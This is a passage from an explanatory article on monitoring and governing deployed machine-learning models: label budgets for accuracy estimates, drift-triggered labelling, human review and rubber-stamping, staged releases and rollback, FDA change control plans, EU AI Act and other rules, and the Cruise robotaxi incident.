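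*Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) describes AETTA, a method that measures disagreement using a single model. AETTA creates variants of the model by randomly switching off parts of the network, estimates accuracy from how much their answers differ, and uses that estimate to trigger resets. This avoids training another model, but the variants share most of their weights, so they are likely to share many errors.

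Models trained differently should share fewer errors. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a foundation model to help evaluate a specialised one. They adjust the foundation model's probabilities to resemble those of the specialised model, combine the two with weights based on confidence, and measure how often the specialised model agrees with the combination. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods on a range of datasets. However, the foundation model could not account for Turin's new definition unless someone supplied it.

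### What a few labels buy

Labels for a random sample of current pictures avoid all these assumptions. If a is the accuracy and m the desired margin of error, the number of labels for 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² · a · (1 − a) / m²

Estimating an accuracy near 90% with a margin of 3 points requires 384 labels. Halving the margin requires four times as many. The number hardly depends on how many pictures the system handles, unless the sample is a large part of them. For a set of 1,000 pictures, 278 labels are enough for the 3-point margin.

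Detecting a large failure takes far fewer labels. If Leeds and Turin each label 50 random photographs, Leeds should find about 5 errors and Turin about 20. An inspector who treats more than 12 errors as a failure would raise a false alarm in Leeds about 0.1% of the time and miss the failure in Turin about 1.3% of the time.

The sample has to be random. Labelling only the pictures with low-confidence predictions would miss confident errors, and relying on complaints would miss errors that users don't notice. The calculation covers only a single estimate, so an operator who repeats it every day needs wider margins or a confidence sequence.

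Unlabelled pictures can make a small sample go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the unlabelled pictures, then use the true labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = disagreement on unlabelled pictures + (true errors − disagreement) on labelled pictures

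where each term is a share of the pictures. Suppose the second model disagrees with the deployed one on 25% of the unlabelled pictures. On 100 labelled pictures, it disagrees on 24, but the deployed model is actually wrong on 32. The correction is 8 points, so the estimated error rate is 33%. The true labels thus reveal the errors that the two models share. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, and a good one makes it more precise.

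Zhang and colleagues tested the combined method on small images with increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels raised it at about step 800. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues never raised it. The test put that monitor at a disadvantage because the deployed model was not adapting, and Schirmer and colleagues had already identified fixed models as their method's weak point. Zhang and colleagues leave combining their own method with test-time adaptation (TTA) to future work.

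Most of the benefit in this test came from having labels at all. The unlabelled pictures shortened the delay by only a fifth. With a language model that answered questions, the alarm came earlier when a stronger second model acted as the judge. It came at step 450 with GPT-4.1, compared with about step 509 with a small open model.

In simulations, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that predictions for unlabelled data could strengthen tests for concept drift when labels were few. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) audits a small labelled sample to estimate risk and guide the choice of intervention, and its simulations allow for late labels.

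### When to ask for a label

An operator can also save labels by choosing when to ask for them. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives a real counterpart to the two factories. A model trained on Californian survey data to predict income had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The average inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 27.8% in South Dakota and 14.9% in Washington, DC.

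In Cao's method, a change in the inputs therefore prompts the monitor to request more labels, and the monitor uses only labels to decide whether to raise an alarm. A rule that chooses its requests from past labels alone may take longer to detect a change. If it labels every hundredth case, a change just after a request goes unexamined for 99 cases. Cao proves that, under suitably strict control of false alarms, any such rule has an extra worst-case delay of about 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases it labels.

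The trigger worked well when harmful changes also altered the inputs. With a budget of 1% of labels, it detected these changes in the income data after an average of 1,063 to 2,030 cases, depending on the state. The best of three rules that relied on past labels took about 3.5 times as long. With a budget of 0.2%, the trigger was only slightly slower, and that rule took 12 to 13 times as long.

The results reversed when Cao changed which answers were wrong and left the inputs unchanged, as in Turin. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm. Each test stopped after 200,000 cases, and the brackets show how many of 500 runs had no alarm by then.

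| Task and label budget | Input trigger | Past labels only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 136,060 (153) | 4,906 (0) | 9,614 (0) |
| Income, 0.2% | 193,622 (458) | 18,957 (0) | 41,934 (4) |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 200,000 (500) | 42,502 (2) | 70,236 (49) |

At 1,000 cases a day, the rule that relied on past labels would take about 5 days to detect the change in the income data on a 1% budget, and 19 days on a 0.2% budget. The combined method is slower because it splits the budget, but it also catches most of the changes that the trigger misses.

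The budget applies only while the inputs look like the original data. In Washington, where the model had become more accurate, the trigger requested more than 99.7% of the labels. An operator with 1,000 cases a day who had planned for ten labels would receive about 998 requests.

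## How changes after deployment are controlled in practice

An alarm helps only if it leads to a suitable response. Engineers can choose from several arrangements, ranging from a frozen model that never changes to a closed loop that changes without human involvement. The arrangements between these extremes differ in what starts a change and who approves it.

| Arrangement | What starts a change | Who or what approves it |
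|---|---|---|
| Human review | A flag on a doubtful answer | A reviewer, one answer at a time |
| Parallel run | A new candidate version | An engineer, after comparing it with the current model |
| Staged release | A candidate that has passed its tests | An engineer or a preset rule, at each stage |
| Automatic rollback | An alarm | A preset rule |
| Limits approved in advance | New data, detected drift or a fixed date | A regulator approves the limits; the manufacturer or its software approves each change within them |

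### People who check flagged answers

Human review sends a model's doubtful answers to a person without changing the model. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, argue that this is practical only if few flags are false alarms. Their detector checked a small network's answers on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. The network misclassified about 30 pictures, and the detector flagged 26 answers in total. The reported correlation between flags and errors, 0.48, implies that about 14 of those were actual errors. A reviewer would have spent almost half the time on correct answers and missed about 16 errors that were never flagged.

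Reviewers can also approve answers by habit. Suppose a detector flags 150 pictures a day, 90 of them wrongly labeled by the model. A careful reviewer corrects all 90, but one who confirms four out of five answers without looking corrects only 18. The records show 150 human checks in both cases. If engineers later use the second reviewer's answers as labels, 72 of the 150 will be wrong, and the engineers may mistake the model's own errors for independent human judgments.

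An operator can measure how readily reviewers agree with the model by mixing in pictures whose answers are known to be wrong. If reviewers catch only 4 out of 20, their approvals are weak evidence that an answer is correct. Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's makes it harder to agree automatically, but takes longer.

Engineers who approve updates can fall into the same habit of careless confirmation. The consequences are larger because a careless approval affects every later picture instead of just one.

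### Parallel runs, staged releases and rollback

In a parallel run, a candidate model classifies the same pictures as the current model, but only the current model's answers take effect. To compare their accuracy, engineers need labels only for the pictures on which the two disagree, because elsewhere both are right or both are wrong. For example, if they disagree on 60 of 1,000 pictures, and the candidate is right on 35 of these, the current model on 15 and neither on 10, the candidate is 2 percentage points more accurate. This method doesn't detect errors where both models give the same wrong answer.

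A parallel run also cannot show what happens when people act on the candidate's answers. In the earlier hospital example, the retrained model predicts that 15 of the 100 patients in group A will deteriorate. During a parallel run, the old model's warnings would still lead to treatment, so 15 would deteriorate and the retrained model would look perfectly calibrated. Once it replaced the old model, those warnings would stop and 60 would deteriorate.

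A staged release can expose this problem because the candidate's answers first take effect for a small share of cases. If the hospital tried the candidate on 10 of the 100 patients, it would expect about 6 of them to deteriorate instead of 1 or 2. That is four or five avoidable events, compared with 45 in a full release.

A gradual release must not expand faster than labels arrive to check the model's predictions. In Kopanitsa's study, labels for the sepsis model could take two weeks. A release that starts with 5% of patients and doubles every day reaches everyone on the sixth day, when many outcomes from the first day may still be unknown.

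Parallel runs and staged releases work best for a fixed version. If a model keeps updating itself, engineers can't assume that their test results still apply a week later. A method like ETA could pass every stage of a release and then collapse.

Automatic rollback restores a stored version of the system when an alarm goes off. It can shorten the time a bad update stays in use, but only if the alarm detects the problem. During a slow decline, the previous version may be almost as bad as the current one, so engineers also need to keep the version they originally tested. Even that version may do worse than the updated one if conditions have changed. Rollback also cannot undo the effects of earlier errors, such as defective parts that have already left the factory.

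### Changes approved in advance in the United States

Regulators have traditionally dealt with "locked" medical models, which always give the same result for the same input. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) describes updating models in separate versions as a possible middle ground between locking them and letting them learn continuously.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new authorisation for a significant change. A predetermined change control plan allows the manufacturer to make specified changes without it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current issue dates from August 2025, and the FDA's summary of it lists the same three parts:

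- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It specifies what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or observed drift. The FDA recommends testing each new version on data that its developers cannot access during development. If a version fails the criteria set in advance and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

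The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each update may lose up to 3 points of accuracy relative to the one before, ten updates could lose 30 points in total even though each one passed its test.

When a device is tested against an imperfect reference standard, such as a doctor's diagnosis, the FDA asks whether the standard's errors are independent of the device's errors. Errors in pseudo-labels are not independent, because they are the model's own. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so the planned change needs a new submission.

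The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning", though the agency notes that they add complexity. The FDA says it will consider plans for such changes in light of the device's benefits and risks. It suggests that manufacturers define "guardrails" for the range of automatic updates, but gives no numerical limits. It mentions rollback only as a question for manufacturers to consider, "if applicable".

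The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force, and departing from the plan can make a device unlawful to sell. A closed-loop system that updates itself without labelled data would be hard to fit into such a plan, because the manufacturer has to explain how it will test each change against a reference standard.

A manufacturer might use another AI model to evaluate updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change an AI judge selects. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how a machine supervisor should itself be evaluated.

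### An update to a lung-scan classifier

A recent update to Fibresolve shows how such a plan works. Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version was a convolutional network. The new version combines that network with a vision transformer that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses only the original model.

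*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the company, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, whose data had not been used to train either model. The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity was more than 10 percentage points lower in the new version.

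| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 | 37 |
| Other patients it correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 | 191 |

The new version passed. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them. This result is encouraging, but ten cases are too few to establish an improvement.

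The 10-point margin is wide for a model that finds only 41% of cases. If that rate fell to 31%, the model would miss about a quarter of the patients the original version identified. The test cases also come from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so they cannot be used to check whether today's patients or scanners differ.

Testing many updates on the same cases also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by luck. If ten useless updates each have a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will prevent repeated use of test data from biasing the results.

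In this case, people designed the new version, trained it and tested it against diagnoses based mostly on surgical tissue. The plan removed the need for a new submission, but they still needed labelled data.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in areas such as hiring and credit, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't prescribe a method, such as a frozen teacher or a reset.

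Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This addresses the risk that reviewers approve outputs out of habit, but a reviewer who is aware of the bias may still approve a case without examining it.

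After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider defined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be.

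Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale. One reason, according to a recital reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, is the risks of systems that continue to learn.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives some providers a reason to avoid significant changes to older designs.

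The requirements will not apply to every classifier. Under a recital of the same regulation, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component, so a factory system that sorts parts by cosmetic scratches would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

### Where regulators want a frozen model

Chinese rules for medical devices are stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the national regulator does not allow models to learn while in use. Manufacturers can retrain a model on new data without a new submission only if its performance does not differ significantly from the last registered version. Even a significant improvement requires a new submission.

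The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also assumes a frozen model. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train before approval and then leave unchanged, so it offers no route to approval for an aircraft system that keeps learning in operation. Aviation rules may eventually address such systems, because the European Union now requires future rules on AI safety components in aviation to take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include the provisions on feedback loops.

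### A robotaxi that pulled over

Freezing a model's weights does not prevent harmful automatic responses. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

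The engineering firm Exponent, hired by Cruise's lawyers, reconstructed what the software had done. The system had detected a collision but mistaken it for a side impact, and it responded to side impacts by leaving the flow of traffic. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them after the impact.

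The car therefore had evidence of its error but did not use that evidence before acting. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. A rule that kept the car stopped after any such collision until a person had checked the cameras would have prevented the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay stopped after a similar collision.

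Human approval is often too slow for driving decisions, but this car had already stopped and could have waited for it. Waiting also has risks, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but after this collision, moving by mistake would do far more harm than waiting was likely to do, and a rollback could not have undone the injury.

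The incident also shows why counting right and wrong answers is not enough to estimate the benefit of correction. A response that helps in 99 minor collisions may still be unacceptable if it makes the vehicle drag a person in the hundredth.

### The cost of not updating

Strict limits on updating can also cause harm. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, argue that changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually make a static model less accurate. They say the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell static models anyway. Plans approved in advance would help only with changes that the manufacturer can foresee. The article is a commentary, and one author works for the device manufacturer Philips, but other evidence supports the concern about static models.

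The fixed models in Kopanitsa's study all declined, but the decline coincided with missing inputs. Restoring the missing data may be a better remedy for that than changing the weights. The gains Lim and colleagues achieved with selective resets are clearer evidence of what an operator gives up by freezing a model.

Regulators also have more systems to examine. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of AI devices authorised by the FDA rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025. Requiring a full review for every small update could delay useful changes for a long time.

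A shortage of people makes it harder to review every doubtful answer than to approve updates. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 864,000 a day. If a detector flagged 2.6% of them, as in the test with handwritten digits, reviewers would have about 22,500 pictures to check. At ten seconds each, that would take eight people working eight-hour shifts. At the same speed, one person could label the random sample of 384 pictures from the earlier monitoring example in just over an hour. Medical scans take longer to label and need an expert, but the sample would still be far smaller than the number of flagged cases.
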